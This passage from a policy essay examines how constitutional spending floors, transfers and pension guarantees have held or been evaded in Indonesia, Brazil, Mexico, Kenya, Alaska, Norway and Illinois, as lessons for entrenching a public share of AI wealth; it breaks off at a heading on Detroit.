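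In the same month, the Court ruled on the 2008 budget, which gave education 15.6 per cent. The Court again left the budget in force, but demanded the full 20 per cent for 2009 and threatened to invalidate that budget if the government fell short. Within days the finance minister, Sri Mulyani, promised to pay "regardless of budgetary constraints", according to NU Online's *Govt to raise spending on education next year* (2008). The draft for 2009 gave education Rp224.44 trillion out of Rp1,122.2 trillion, exactly 20 per cent. The education minister acknowledged that teachers' salaries would take half of that sum.

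The threat to void the budget raised L in the test B > p × L. The salaries ruling had already lowered B by reducing the new money the government had to find, so complying after 2008 was much cheaper than it would have been in 2005.

The clause still seems to have brought more money to schools. According to the World Bank's *Spending more or spending better* (2013), the education budget grew by more than 120 per cent in real terms between 2001 and 2009, largely because of the 20 per cent rule. The Bank says most of the growth came in 2009, but it puts that year's increase at 20 per cent, which would account for less than a third of the total. If that figure is right, the clause and the lawsuits were raising spending for years before any government fully complied.

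The share of 15-year-olds from the poorest fifth of households who were in school rose from 60 to 80 per cent between 2006 and 2010. Rising incomes probably helped too. Test scores remained among the lowest in international comparisons, and the World Bank thinks guaranteed money gave officials less reason to spend it well.

The rule also made the education budget hard to plan. Because education must be a fifth of total spending, every four extra rupiah spent on anything else requires one more for education. When oil prices rose, so did Indonesia's spending on fuel subsidies, and schools and universities received an unplanned windfall in the middle of the year. A share of AI profits could also be hard to plan for if stock prices swung sharply.

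Local governments have complied less. The World Bank found that 112 of 508 districts and cities budgeted less than 20 per cent for education. The Constitutional Court reviews national laws, not local budgets, so it cannot use the threat that worked in 2008 against them.

### Are school meals education?

In 2025 President Prabowo Subianto began a free meals programme intended to feed 83 million schoolchildren and expectant mothers. The 2026 budget set aside Rp769 trillion for education, including Rp223 trillion for the meals. The remaining Rp546 trillion was about 14 per cent of the budget, less than the 15.6 per cent that the Court rejected in 2008.

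The government did this through a note to the budget law that listed meals as an operating cost of education. It told the Court that good nutrition is part of the educational process, and Indonesia's parliament, DPR RI (2026), argued that the education budget covers more than formal schooling. Hungry children do learn less, but clean water, health care and school transport also help children learn. If the state could charge all of them to education, the 20 per cent would protect very little, as Nurjani, Budiaman and Sukarman (2026) argue in *Ratio Decidendi Mahkamah Konstitusi dalam Putusan Nomor 40/PUU-XXIV/2026*.

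Students and educators sued. A history teacher told the judges that the programme had coincided with pay cuts and the end of teachers' contracts, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesia court bars use of education budget to fund free meals* (2026). On 30 July 2026 the Court ruled largely in the petitioners' favour. Justice Enny Nurbaningsih said that the 20 per cent must pay for students, teachers and other staff, buildings, curricula, and the evaluation and development of education. The judges praised the meals as a remedy for stunted growth but said that the programme needed its own budget.

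The Court gave the government until the 2028 budget to separate the free meals programme from the education budget. It allowed meals to stay in the 2027 education budget only if they did not reduce the 20 per cent minimum, according to Xinhua's *Indonesia's top court rules free meal program to be separated from education* (2026). Some of the petitioners criticised the judges for not ordering an immediate revision of the 2026 and 2027 budgets, as Uli (2026) reports in *Court ruling on free meals funding gets cautious welcome*. Nurjani and colleagues defend the delay, arguing that the government had already made plans and signed contracts. Schools do not get back the education money spent on meals in 2026.

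The government promised not to get around the ruling, according to CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Janji Tak Mau 'Akali' Putusan MK soal Anggaran MBG* (2026). But two weeks after the ruling, its draft 2027 budget still listed the meals under education, according to Harian Jogja's *Anggaran Pendidikan 2027 Naik Jadi Rp820 Triliun untuk Apa Saja?* (2026).

By October, Indonesia's education budget for 2027 stood at Rp824 trillion (Harian Jogja, *Anggaran Pendidikan 2027 Capai Rp824 Triliun, Ini Rinciannya*, 2026). The whole budget stood at Rp4,106 trillion (Putra, *APBN 2027*, 2026), a fifth of which is about Rp821 trillion. Under the Court's condition, the education budget could therefore cover at most Rp3 trillion of the meals programme, which is budgeted at Rp240 trillion (CNN Indonesia, *Bos BGN Buka-bukaan soal Rincian Anggaran MBG Rp240 T di 2027*, 2026). If the government charged the whole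 programme to education, schools would again get about 14 per cent of the whole budget.

In September the Court added that the House of Representatives must approve any policy that fundamentally changes how much the central government spends on each function (Uli 2026, *Court decision tightens House oversight on free meals funding*). That should stop ministers from moving money quietly, but it would not have stopped the meals clause, since the House passed the 2026 budget and then defended it in court.

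### Brazil: floors, a release clause and a cap

Brazil's 1988 constitution requires the federal government to spend at least 18 per cent of its tax revenue on education, and states and municipalities at least 25 per cent. A 2000 amendment set minimums for health spending of 12 per cent for states and 15 per cent for municipalities, and a 2015 amendment phased in a federal minimum of 15 per cent.

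Some Brazilian states at first met the health floor by counting sanitation works, food programmes or the pensions of retired staff. Congress largely ended this in 2012 with a law that defines what counts as health spending. The country's education law had excluded food programmes from the education floor since 1996, so a government could not have counted school meals towards it, as Indonesia's did.

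The federal government found a way to reduce R instead. In 1994 Congress added a temporary clause to the constitution that released 20 per cent of earmarked federal revenue for any use. For education, this meant that the 18 per cent applied to only four fifths of the revenue:

$$0.18 \times 0.80 = 0.144$$

The floor therefore fell to 14.4 per cent of revenue, although the floor in the education article was still 18. Congress gradually exempted education from the release between 2009 and 2011. It has kept renewing the release clause, later raising the rate to 30 per cent, and the latest extension runs to 2032.

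In December 2016, during a deep recession, Brazil's Congress amended the constitution to cap federal spending for 20 years. Spending, apart from interest on the debt and a few other items, could grow no faster than prices. From 2018, the minimum federal spending on health and education was also tied to prices instead of revenue.

If revenue starts at 100 and grows by 3 per cent a year after inflation, it reaches about 181 after 20 years. A health floor that starts at 15 and rises only with inflation would then be about 8 per cent of revenue, down from 15 per cent. By 2019 federal health spending had fallen to about 13.5 per cent of the revenue on which the floor had been based.

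The cap was itself a precommitment, but amending Brazil's constitution takes a three-fifths majority in two votes in each house of Congress, and governments have often won those votes. In December 2021, ten months before an election, Congress changed how the cap measured inflation and postponed payment of part of the government's court-ordered debts. This allowed more than R$100 billion of other spending in 2022, including larger cash transfers. The Supreme Federal Court later ruled the postponement unconstitutional, and the government paid off about R$90 billion of the debts at the end of 2023.

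After Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won the 2022 election, Congress passed another amendment that let a law replace the cap. The law came in August 2023, and the old floors returned. The cap was meant to last until 2036 but lasted less than seven years, and weaker floors had remained in force under it. Municipalities on average spend well over the required 15 per cent of their revenue on health.

Brazil has also written cash payments into its constitution. Poor people who are elderly or disabled have a right to a monthly benefit equal to the minimum wage, and no public pension that replaces earnings may be lower than that. Tying these payments to the minimum wage has worked well for recipients, because the minimum wage has more than doubled in real terms since the mid-1990s, and a government cannot hold down the benefit without holding down the minimum wage too. In 2019 Jair Bolsonaro's government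 proposed paying poor people in their sixties only R$400 a month, when the minimum wage was R$998. The change needed a constitutional amendment, and Congress dropped it from the pension reform but passed much of the rest, including a higher retirement age.

A newer clause, from 2021, gives every socially vulnerable Brazilian a right to a basic family income, but ordinary law sets the amount and conditions, subject to the budget rules. A government could honour the clause with a very small payment.

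### Mexico: no cuts after inflation

In 2020 Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, secured an amendment that put old-age pensions, support for people with permanent disabilities and scholarships for poor students into Article 4 of the constitution. A second amendment, in December 2024 under his successor Claudia Sheinbaum, set the pension age at 65 for everybody and widened support for disabled people. The state must not budget less for these transfers, after inflation, than it did the year before.

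The pension's budget rose from about 100 billion pesos in 2019 to 465 billion in 2024, and the payment rose from 2,550 to 6,000 pesos every two months. The clause only forbids cuts, so it did not require these increases. López Obrador's government chose to raise the payments, and to lower the eligibility age from 68 to 65 three years before the constitution required it. The transfers contributed to the fall in poverty over these years, though higher wages probably contributed more.

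Since the second amendment the increases have been much smaller. The payment went up to 6,200 pesos in 2025 and 6,400 in 2026, but prices rose by about 4.2 per cent during 2024 and 3.7 per cent during 2025. To keep its value, the payment would have had to reach

$$6{,}000 \times 1.042 \times 1.037 \approx 6{,}480\ \text{pesos}$$

Each pensioner has therefore lost a little over 1 per cent. The total budget kept growing, to about 483 billion pesos in 2025 and 526 billion in 2026, partly because more people turned 65. The bar applies to the total budget, so in an ageing country a government can comply with it while the value of each pension slowly falls.

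Article 4 also promises free health care to people without social security, but the government has kept that promise much less well. The number of Mexicans without access to health services rose from about 20 million in 2018 to 50 million in 2022, after the government abolished a public insurance scheme for people outside formal employment. It was still about 44 million in 2024. Article 4 sets no number for health care, and protecting the transfers may have made health spending easier to cut.

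Nobody yet knows whether the bar would restrain a government that wanted to cut the pension. The same party, Morena, has governed throughout, and about 13 million pensioners would notice a cut and could vote against the government that made it. An amendment takes two thirds of the votes in each house of Congress and the approval of most state legislatures. In 2024 Morena and its allies amended the constitution within a few weeks to replace the country's judges with elected ones, so a new majority of the same size could presumably remove the bar as quickly.

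### Kenya: a small share that mostly did not arrive

Kenya's 2010 constitution created an Equalisation Fund to bring water, roads, clinics and electricity in marginalised areas up to the standard of the rest of the country. Article 204 requires the national government to pay 0.5 per cent of its revenue into the fund every year. Although this share is tiny compared with those in other countries' clauses, the Treasury paid in only about 12 billion of the more than 40 billion shillings due over roughly the first ten years.

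Part of the shortfall came from a dispute about who should spend the money. The national government ran the projects through its own ministries under guidelines it issued in 2015. The county governors argued that services such as water and clinics were their responsibility, and in 2019 the High Court agreed and quashed the guidelines. New regulations followed only in 2021. In the meantime the Treasury kept most of the money the fund should have received, and people in the dry northern counties waited for boreholes and roads.

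The wording of the clause also made the payments smaller. The government calculates the 0.5 per cent from the most recent audited accounts that the National Assembly has approved, which can be several years old. If revenue has grown from 600 to 1,000 since those accounts, the government legally owes the fund 3 instead of 5. The same lag would reduce a share of AI wealth far more if that wealth doubled every year or two.

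The fund will lapse in August 2030, 20 years after the constitution took effect, unless Parliament extends it. Any money the Treasury still owes the fund by then may be hard to collect.

The sum was so small that the Treasury had little to gain by keeping it, and this low B should have made payment likely, but the Treasury also had almost nothing to lose by not paying. No Kenyan court threatened to void the budget, as an Indonesian court did in 2008, and the people the fund was meant to help are few, poor and far from Nairobi. Indonesia's teachers, by contrast, had a national association that kept going back to court until the government paid, and Mexico's pensioners are spread across every constituency.

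## Alaska's oil fund: protected capital, unprotected dividend

Kenya's Treasury withheld most of a constitutional payment that would have cost it very little. Alaska is a closer test of what a constitution adds, because the state protected its oil fund's capital in the constitution but left the dividend in ordinary law.

The Alaska Permanent Fund is a sovereign wealth fund that invests part of the state's oil income. The state constitution has protected the fund's principal since 1976. Each eligible resident receives a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings, but a statute, not the constitution, sets that payment. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026), which manages the fund, reports that the principal stood at $59.4 billion in September 2026. No legislature has spent any of it. The 2026 dividend was $1,200, about a third of what the statute prescribes.

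The same voters, politicians and oil prices affected both the protected principal and the unprotected dividend, so this case is the closest to a controlled experiment among those here. The comparison is imperfect because spending the principal would shrink the fund's income in every later year, which gives politicians a reason to leave it alone that does not apply to the dividend.

### What Alaskans voted for in 1976

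In 1976 oil was about to flow from Prudhoe Bay. Governor Jay Hammond wanted to save some of the proceeds for later generations and keep the government from wasting the money. Voters approved his constitutional amendment creating the fund by 75,588 to 38,518, according to Commonwealth North's *What's New*. The state must put at least a quarter of its royalties and certain other mineral income into the fund, and may use the principal only for investments that produce income. To spend the principal, politicians would need another amendment, which takes two thirds of each house of the legislature and then a majority of voters.

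The amendment does not contain the word "dividend". Its only sentence on the fund's income requires that income to go into the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law".

In 1980 the legislature decided to pay residents a dividend that rose with the number of years they had lived in Alaska. The United States Supreme Court struck that scheme down because it treated newer residents unequally, so in 1982 the state paid everyone the same $1,000. The statutory formula for later dividends is

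$$\text{dividend} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.21 \times (N_1 + N_2 + N_3 + N_4 + N_5) - A}{n}$$

where the Ns are the fund's net income in each of the last five financial years, A is an adjustment for administration and similar items, and n is the number of recipients. Twenty-one per cent of five years' income is slightly more than one average year's income, so recipients share about half of a typical year's earnings. Averaging over five years keeps one bad year on the stock market from wiping out the payment.

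Brad Keithley, who runs a group that campaigns for the dividend, works through the 2016 figures in *What would the amount of the PFD have been*. The fund had earned about $13.1 billion over five years. Twenty-one per cent of that is $2.758 billion, and half of that is $1.379 billion. The state had 638,178 recipients that year, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, so each would have received $2,161 before adjustments. An opinion column in Alaska Watchman (2026) gives the final figure as $2,052.

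### The veto of 2016

For more than thirty years, the legislature approved the dividend amount set by the formula every year, although no court had decided whether it had to. Then the price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in 2014 to under $30 in early 2016. Alaska, which has no state income tax or general sales tax, lost much of its revenue.

In May 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends. In June Governor Bill Walker used his line-item veto to cut this to $695.65 million. Legislators met in July but did not vote on overriding him. Each recipient got $1,022, compared with $2,072 the year before.

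The fall in oil prices had raised B in the test B > p × L, because the state now badly needed the money. Walker also had little reason to fear the courts, though that became clear only when somebody sued.

### Why the dividend has to compete every year

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators asked the courts to set the veto aside. They read "unless otherwise provided by law" as permission for the legislature to reserve the fund's income for dividends by statute. If they were right, the formula amount would move to the dividend account each year without a vote of the legislature, so a governor would have nothing to veto.

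The Alaska Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in August 2017. In *Wielechowski v. State*, Justice Winfree began with a constitutional clause, older than the fund, under which state revenue "shall not be dedicated to any special purpose". Its drafters in the 1950s called dedicated revenue "a fiscal evil" because they wanted the legislature and the governor to weigh every use of public money against every other use each year. The Court had held in 1982 that the ban covers revenue from any source, which includes the fund's income.

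The 1976 amendment made an exception to the ban, but only for dedications "as provided in" the section that created the fund. That section dedicates a quarter of certain mineral revenues to the fund's principal, but it does not dedicate the income. Winfree read the words "unless otherwise provided by law" as allowing the legislature to keep the income outside the general fund. The legislature had done that by creating the earnings reserve, a separate account within the Permanent Fund that legislators can spend. On Wielechowski's reading, a legislature could have dedicated the income to any purpose for as long as it liked, and Winfree thought so broad an exception would defeat the ban.

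Wielechowski also relied on the amendment's history. A 1976 House committee report said the wording would give later legislatures "maximum flexibility" and mentioned a dividend as one possible use of the income. Winfree replied that a legislature can choose to pay a dividend every year without dedicating any money to it. He found almost no discussion of dedicated income among the drafters, and nothing in the ballot question or the newspapers that told voters they were approving a dedication.

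Since the income was not dedicated, it could be paid out only if the legislature appropriated it, and the governor could veto part of the appropriation. The statute's mandatory wording made no difference, because the Court had already let another governor veto a bonus for older residents that a statute required. Winfree wrote that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". Exempting the dividend from that competition would take another constitutional amendment.

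### Formula and payment since 2016

Most of the formula figures below are estimates because, according to Keithley, no official source regularly publishes what the formula would have paid. The amounts actually paid are official figures.

| Year | Formula dividend | Paid | Share of formula paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2,052 | $1,022 | 50% |
| 2017 | about $2,300 | $1,100 | 48% |
| 2018 | about $2,900 | $1,600 | 55% |
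| 2019 | about $3,000 | $1,606 | 54% |
| 2020 | about $3,100 | $992 | 32% |
| 2021 | about $3,900 | $1,114 | 29% |
| 2022 | about $3,800 | $3,284 | 86% |
| 2023 | over $2,600 | $1,312 | under 50% |
| 2024 | about $3,640 | $1,702 | 47% |
| 2025 | about $3,800 | $1,000 | 26% |
| 2026 | about $3,800 | $1,200 | 32% |

The 2017 estimate comes from the Anchorage Daily News' *How much would your PFD have been if Alaska weren't broke?* (2017). The 2018 figure is that year's payment plus the $1,328 that Walker's successor, Mike Dunleavy, later proposed to repay each recipient. The 2019 and 2020 figures are the formula totals from the 2019 and 2020 editions of the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Fund Financial History & Projections*, divided by the number of recipients, with a small allowance for costs.

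The 2021 figure is the least certain. *Fiscal News*, from the legislature's budget office, estimated it at about $3,077 before that year's boom in share prices. Alaska Landmine's *Latest Permanent Fund projections show statutory PFD would consume over 80%* later put the total dividend under the formula at almost 82 per cent of the money withdrawn from the fund, or about $3,900 each. The same article gives the 2022 projection. For 2023 the table relies on Keithley's finding that the cut was larger than the payment in five of the eight years from 2016. His 2024 figures are in *The Legislature to Alaska families*.

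The 2025 estimate is from Fortune (2025). The 2026 estimate is the dividend in the budget that reached the House floor, according to KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). The payments for 2022, 2024 and 2026 include extra sums for "energy relief". The 2026 energy relief was $200, according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

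Alaskans have not received the full formula dividend in any year since the veto. Adjusted for inflation, the 2025 payment was the smallest in the programme's history, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Keithley's figure for the average cut from 2016 to 2024, $1,659 a year, adds up to about $15,000 a person, or roughly $20,000 with the next two years included. The Alaska Watchman column claims a loss of $32,683, but it assumes that every recipient would have invested the whole difference in shares.

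Since 2020, legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). From 2021 to 2026 the average was about $2,060 in election years and $1,140 in the others. High oil prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine explain part of the 2022 peak. Still, voters seem to get some of the money that the courts would not order legislators to pay, though only every other year.

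The Sanders bill cites several of these dividends as evidence that a public fund can pay citizens, but it leaves its own payments to yearly votes, which is the weaker half of Alaska's design.

### A limit on withdrawals, and what services take

Until 2018 the state had used the fund's earnings mainly for dividends. That year the legislature also began using them to pay for state services, and passed a law limiting how much it could take. The limit is now 5 per cent of the fund's average market value over five earlier years. The draw for the 2027 financial year is $4.0 billion, so the average value must be about $80 billion.

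The law did not say how to divide the draw, and the old dividend formula stayed in force beside it. Paying about 625,000 people $3,800 each would cost roughly $2.4 billion, or 60 per cent of the draw. The legislature has instead paid for services and construction first and used what was left for dividends, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *If it holds, Alaska's new revenue forecast would shrink the deficit* (2021). The $1,000 dividend of 2025 cost about $685 million, which would be 17 per cent of the 2027 draw, leaving 83 per cent for state services. The draw is projected to provide 59 per cent of the money the legislature can spend as it likes, according to *The Impact of Constitutionalizing the POMV and Capping the Draw*.

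Legislators have broadly kept to the withdrawal limit but ignored the dividend formula, although both are only statutes. Constitutional protection therefore cannot fully explain which rules survive. Breaking the withdrawal limit would leave later legislatures with less money for their budgets, whereas cutting the dividend leaves them with more.

The constitution also leaves the principal exposed to inflation. A statute calls for yearly transfers from the earnings reserve to make up the loss, but these too need an appropriation, and the legislature made none for the 2026 financial year. If prices rise by 3 per cent, the principal needs about $1.8 billion to keep its purchasing power. A statute also raises the fund's share of royalties from newer leases to half, but in several lean years after 2016 the legislature deposited only the quarter that the constitution requires.

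### Attempts to put the dividend in the constitution

Because the Court had said an amendment would settle the matter, dividend supporters have repeatedly tried to pass one. A proposal in the Alaska Legislature in 2015 and 2016 would have made the formula amount the constitutional minimum for the dividend, but it failed.

Dunleavy won the 2018 election for governor after promising to pay the full dividend. In 2021 he proposed writing a payment of half the yearly draw into the constitution, along with a fund that lowers electricity costs in rural areas. The leaders of both houses welcomed the idea at his news conference, but it never won the two-thirds votes it needed, which Alaska Public Media's *New proposal from Gov. Dunleavy would put PFD in constitution* (2021) had described as "far from assured".

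That summer a working group of eight legislators, from the left and right of both parties, agreed that the dividend needed constitutional protection. They insisted on a single package that would also restrict withdrawals, change the state's spending limit and close the deficit. In May 2022 a House committee took up a draft that would have required the legislature to pay dividends under a formula set by law, but it went no further. That year voters also rejected a constitutional convention by more than two to one, although some dividend supporters had campaigned for it.

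The House voted down another proposal to guarantee the dividend in April 2024, according to the Juneau Empire's *This year's Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*. A later proposal, SJR 5, would have required voters' approval for any change the legislature made to the dividend formula. Keithley writes in *Dahlstrom is gaslighting Alaskans* that it had no hearings in the Senate. In January 2026 Dunleavy tried again, proposing an amendment that would guarantee half of the draw for dividends from 2028. It has been in the Senate Finance Committee since 23 January, according to the Alaska Legislature's *SJR 23* (2026), and will lapse when a new legislature meets in January 2027.

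These proposals differ in how much they would bind a later legislature. The 2022 draft would have guaranteed a dividend but left its size to ordinary law, so a legislature could have complied by changing the formula to pay ten dollars. A requirement to pay residents half of the draw would be much harder to evade. Legislators could not take another dollar from the fund for services without also paying residents a dollar, so everyone who depends on state services would have a reason to want a large draw. This matching requirement is also why the idea meets so much resistance.

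### The case against a guaranteed dividend

Half of a $4.0 billion draw is $2.0 billion, about $1.3 billion more than the state spent on the 2025 dividend. The state's education department, its largest, spends about $1.4 billion. If the legislature had to pay the larger dividend, it would need to raise taxes, cut services by a similar amount or draw on savings.

The Peninsula Clarion column *Dunleavy writing constitutional checks he can't cover* makes this objection to Dunleavy's 2026 proposal. The columnist supports protecting the whole fund from overspending but calls the guaranteed dividend of about $3,300 in 2028 the plan's unhealthy ingredient. Some conservatives agree that the math doesn't work. Dave Bronson, a Republican who ran for governor in 2026, said the state could not pay the full dividend by cutting spending because "it's not mathematically possible" (News From The States,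 2026).

In the 2026 budget, legislators traded part of the dividend for school funding. The version that reached the House floor had a dividend of roughly $3,800, which required a supermajority vote. The House cut the dividend to $1,500, added money for schools, and passed the budget 21 to 19. The final deal gave each resident $1,000 plus the $200 energy payment and included a one-time increase in school funding, according to KSTK (2026). A constitutional share would have taken that choice away from legislators, as the drafters of the 1950s feared.

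Walker, who cast the 2016 veto, ran again in 2026 on a plan to pay every resident $10,000 and end the dividend permanently, according to *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (Stone, 2026). The plan would cost about $6 billion. Each resident would receive the equivalent of ten years of dividends at the 2025 rate, but less than three years' worth at the formula rate.

Supporters of the dividend reply that the state can tax instead of cutting it. Cutting every dividend by $2,800 takes the same amount from a cleaner as from a surgeon, whereas an income tax would take more from the surgeon and would also reach people who work in Alaska but live elsewhere. Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, has called the cut "the most regressive tax ever proposed". This is a strong objection to the way Alaska has closed its deficit, but it does not show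 that the state could afford the formula amount. Dunleavy proposed a broad new tax in the same year as his amendment. Entrenching a dividend would probably push Alaska towards taxes, but legislators could still refuse to raise them and underfund the schools.

### The governor-elect's amendment

Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, a Democrat who served ten years in the Alaska House and helped lead the 2021 working group, takes office as governor on 7 December 2026. During the campaign, he called for a constitutional limit on withdrawals from the fund (Alaska Public Media, *Why Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins thinks he can win the Alaska governor's race*, 2026). He also wanted to replace the old dividend formula with a share of the yearly draw. As a legislator he had supported dividends of $1,000 to $2,000, and he said anything larger would need new revenue.

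Keithley writes in *The fiscal amendment* (2026) that Kreiss-Tomkins still intends to seek an amendment, and discusses one that would merge the principal and the earnings reserve into a single account. The state can now draw only on the reserve. In September 2026 the reserve held $10.6 billion of realized earnings beyond the money already set aside for the 2027 draw, enough for two to three more years of withdrawals if the fund earned nothing. After that the draw would stop, even with $59.4 billion in the principal. A single account with a constitutional limit on withdrawals would remove that risk.

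Keithley objects that in bad years the merger would let the state spend principal that is now protected, so he sees it as a way to protect government spending. The merger alone would not protect the dividend, because the legislature would still decide how much of the draw to pay out. Keithley wants the amendment to reserve half of the draw for residents, although he calculates that this would pay them an average of 29 per cent less than the formula would from 2028 to 2036. After ten years of cuts, even the dividend's advocates would accept a smaller amount if it were guaranteed.

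According to Keithley, Kreiss-Tomkins has said he would consider a constitutional dividend as part of a wider compromise with new revenue and a new formula. In the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Governor-elect JKT Shares Views In Hometown Paper Interview* (2026), he also promised to increase school funding to make up for years of inflation. His first budget, due on 15 December, must fund both from the same draw. The amendment would need support from legislators who want a guaranteed dividend and from those who want to spend that money on schools, and neither group has come near two thirds on its own.

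### Norway

Norway saves its oil money on a far larger scale and pays no dividend to individuals. Its Government Pension Fund Global passed 20 trillion kroner in 2025, about 3.6 million per inhabitant. The state puts its net oil income into the fund, and parliament votes each year on how much to take out for the ordinary budget, which pays for hospitals, schools and pensions. Since 2001 governments have followed a rule that, over time, they should take out no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. They estimated that return at 4 per cent until 2017 and have used 3 per cent since then. The government proposed the rule in a report to parliament and most parties endorsed it, but it is not in the constitution or any statute.

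Norway's spending rule has held well. Governments spent more than the rate after the 2008 financial crisis and again during the pandemic, as the rule allows in a downturn, and then came back below it. The Progress Party opposed the rule in 2001, but a finance minister from that party lowered the rate to 3 per cent in 2017. The rule has also been easy to follow, because the fund grew so fast that even a smaller percentage gave politicians more to spend. Withdrawals now cover about a quarter of the state budget. A long fall in share prices would make the rule much harder to keep. Governments would have to cut services or raise taxes to comply, and no citizen could sue them if they didn't.

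## Promises held as contracts or property: pensions in Illinois, Detroit, Argentina, Hungary and Poland

A retired teacher in Illinois has a much stronger legal claim to her pension than Alaskans have to their dividend. The state constitution makes her pension a contract, a formula fixes the amount, and the courts will enforce it. A government that wanted to make a lasting promise to share AI wealth could copy this and owe each citizen a stated sum. It could also put assets into an account in each citizen's name, as Argentina, Hungary and Poland did for workers saving for retirement.

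### Illinois: a pension that legislators cannot cut

Before 1970, many public employees in Illinois had no choice about joining their pension scheme, and courts treated those pensions as gifts that the state could withdraw at will. Legislators also put too little money aside. Delegates to the convention that wrote the 1970 constitution heard that the shortfall had grown from about $359 million to almost $2.5 billion in 22 years. One delegate called the yearly contribution a "political football", because the party in power reduced it whenever the budget didn't balance.

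The delegates borrowed a clause from New York's constitution. It makes membership of a public pension scheme "an enforceable contractual relationship, the benefits of which shall not be diminished or impaired". For most state employees who also pay into Social Security, the benefit is

$$\text{monthly pension} = 0.0167 \times \text{years of service} \times \text{final average monthly pay}$$

Someone with 30 years of service and average pay of $1,800 a month gets a pension of $901.80 a month, rising by 3 per cent a year. The clause protects this formula from the day an employee joins, so legislators cannot change it during her career. They can offer less to future employees, and did so for everyone who joined from 2011.

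By June 2013 the five state schemes held 41.1 per cent of the money they needed, and rating agencies had downgraded the state's debt. In December the legislature cut the pensions of existing members. The law raised the retirement age by up to five years for younger employees, limited the pay that counted towards a pension, replaced the 3 per cent increases with smaller ones, and cancelled between one and five of the increases. Losing five increases would leave a pension about 14 per cent lower in every later year. The sponsors expected the law to reduce the shortfall by $21.4 billion.

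By the time the case reached the Illinois Supreme Court, the government had all but conceded that these cuts broke the clause. It argued instead that a fiscal emergency let legislators override the clause under the "police power", a state's general authority to protect public welfare. All seven judges rejected this argument in *In re Pension Reform Litigation* (2015).

The judges pointed out that the drafters had rejected such an exception. In 1970 the head of the state's pension commission proposed wording that would have let legislators make "reasonable modifications", but the clause's sponsor could find no other delegates who supported the wording. The judges also blamed the legislature for most of the crisis. If an emergency could suspend the clause, legislators could underfund the pensions for years and then cite the shortfall to justify cutting them. The cuts were also not a last resort,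 since legislators had let a temporary income tax increase expire while they were arguing about pensions.

Skeel (2015), in *Pension Protection in the Illinois Supreme Court*, was surprised by how broad the ruling was, which suggested that the state could never reduce these pensions, however bad its finances became. The judges had some personal interest in a broad reading, because the same clause protects their own pensions, although the 2013 law left those alone. Still, the text and the convention record also support a broad reading.

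Two other rulings extended the protection. The Illinois Supreme Court's *Kanerva v. Weems* (2014) applied the clause to the state's subsidy for retired employees' health insurance. In 2016 the Court struck down cuts to Chicago's city pensions (reviewed in Madiar 2016, *Illinois Public Pensions*). Chicago had offered its employees lower benefits in exchange for a commitment to fund the schemes properly, and argued that employees would be better off because the schemes were heading for insolvency. The judges replied that members already had a right to their full pensions, whether or not the schemes had the money.

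In the test B > p × L, p is close to 1 for an Illinois legislature that cuts existing pensions, because it is almost certain to lose in court. Judges blocked the 2013 law before it took effect, so the state saved nothing.

### Nobody can make Illinois save

The clause protects the pension but not the fund that is supposed to pay for it. Teachers sued in 1975 after the governor cut the money for their pension schemes, and lost. Police officers lost a similar case over local contributions in 1996, when the Illinois Supreme Court held in *McNamee v. State of Illinois* that the clause guarantees only the right to receive benefits.

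Members lost the third attempt even though they had a statute on their side. A 1989 law required the state to increase its contributions over seven years, to a level that would pay off the shortfall over 40 years. The state paid less, so members sued. While the case was on appeal, the legislature replaced the law with a weaker one that aimed for 90 per cent funding instead of 100 and allowed 50 years to get there. In *People ex rel. Sklodowski v. Illinois* (1998), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that neither the constitution nor the 1989 law gave members a right to any level of funding. Members could sue only if a fund was "on the verge of default or imminent bankruptcy", and their claim that the money could run out by 2008 or 2009 was not enough.

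New York's judges interpreted the same words differently. In 1993 the state's highest court struck down a new way of calculating pension contributions that the legislature had adopted to relieve a budget crisis. An Illinois delegate had told the 1970 convention that New York's pension funds had been full since that state adopted the clause in 1938, and he hoped for the same effect in Illinois. The clause didn't have that effect there, partly because the Illinois judges saw funding as a political matter and left it to the legislature.

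The 2013 law would have let the schemes' boards sue the state for missing contributions. The same law also cut pensions, and the judges struck down all of it.

*Special Pension Briefing* (Bae, Fast and colleagues, 2025) puts the shortfall of the five state schemes at $143.5 billion on 30 June 2025, at market prices. The schemes held 47.8 per cent of what they needed, up from about 41.8 per cent just before the clause took effect. For the financial year that began in July 2026, the state's contribution is $11.9 billion, but the schemes' actuaries calculate that $17.0 billion is needed. Only $2.6 billion of the cost comes from pensions that employees will earn during the year. Most of the rest pays for earlier shortfalls and the interest on them. The Illinois Auditor General's *2025 State Actuary Rpt Digest* (2025) reports that the legal method for setting contributions does not fund the schemes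 adequately.

Illinois has the largest state and local pension shortfall per resident of any state, $17,325, according to *State and local governments report $1.55 trillion in net pension liabilities* (Christensen and Myers, 2026). Yet a separate Illinois scheme for local government employees, covered by the same clause, was 96.7 per cent funded in 2013. Local employers pay into that scheme instead of the state legislature, and if one falls behind, the scheme can have the money taken out of the employer's state grants.

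Illinois pensioners have kept their full pensions. Taxpayers and newer employees, who earn smaller pensions, have paid for the legislature's failure to save. The state can still reduce what it owes by agreement, since the parties to a contract can change it. Since 2018, a programme has let employees give up part of their pension for cash. By 2025 it had reduced the shortfall by about $1.5 billion, or 1 per cent. The legislature extended it in June 2026 (Reed 2026, *Extension of pension buyout program to drop $144B liability*). Governor JB Pritzker had proposed several pension changes in his budget, and two of them passed (Shea 2026, *Pritzker secures passage of parts of Illinois pension proposal*).

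### Detroit: a contract is what bankruptcy cuts

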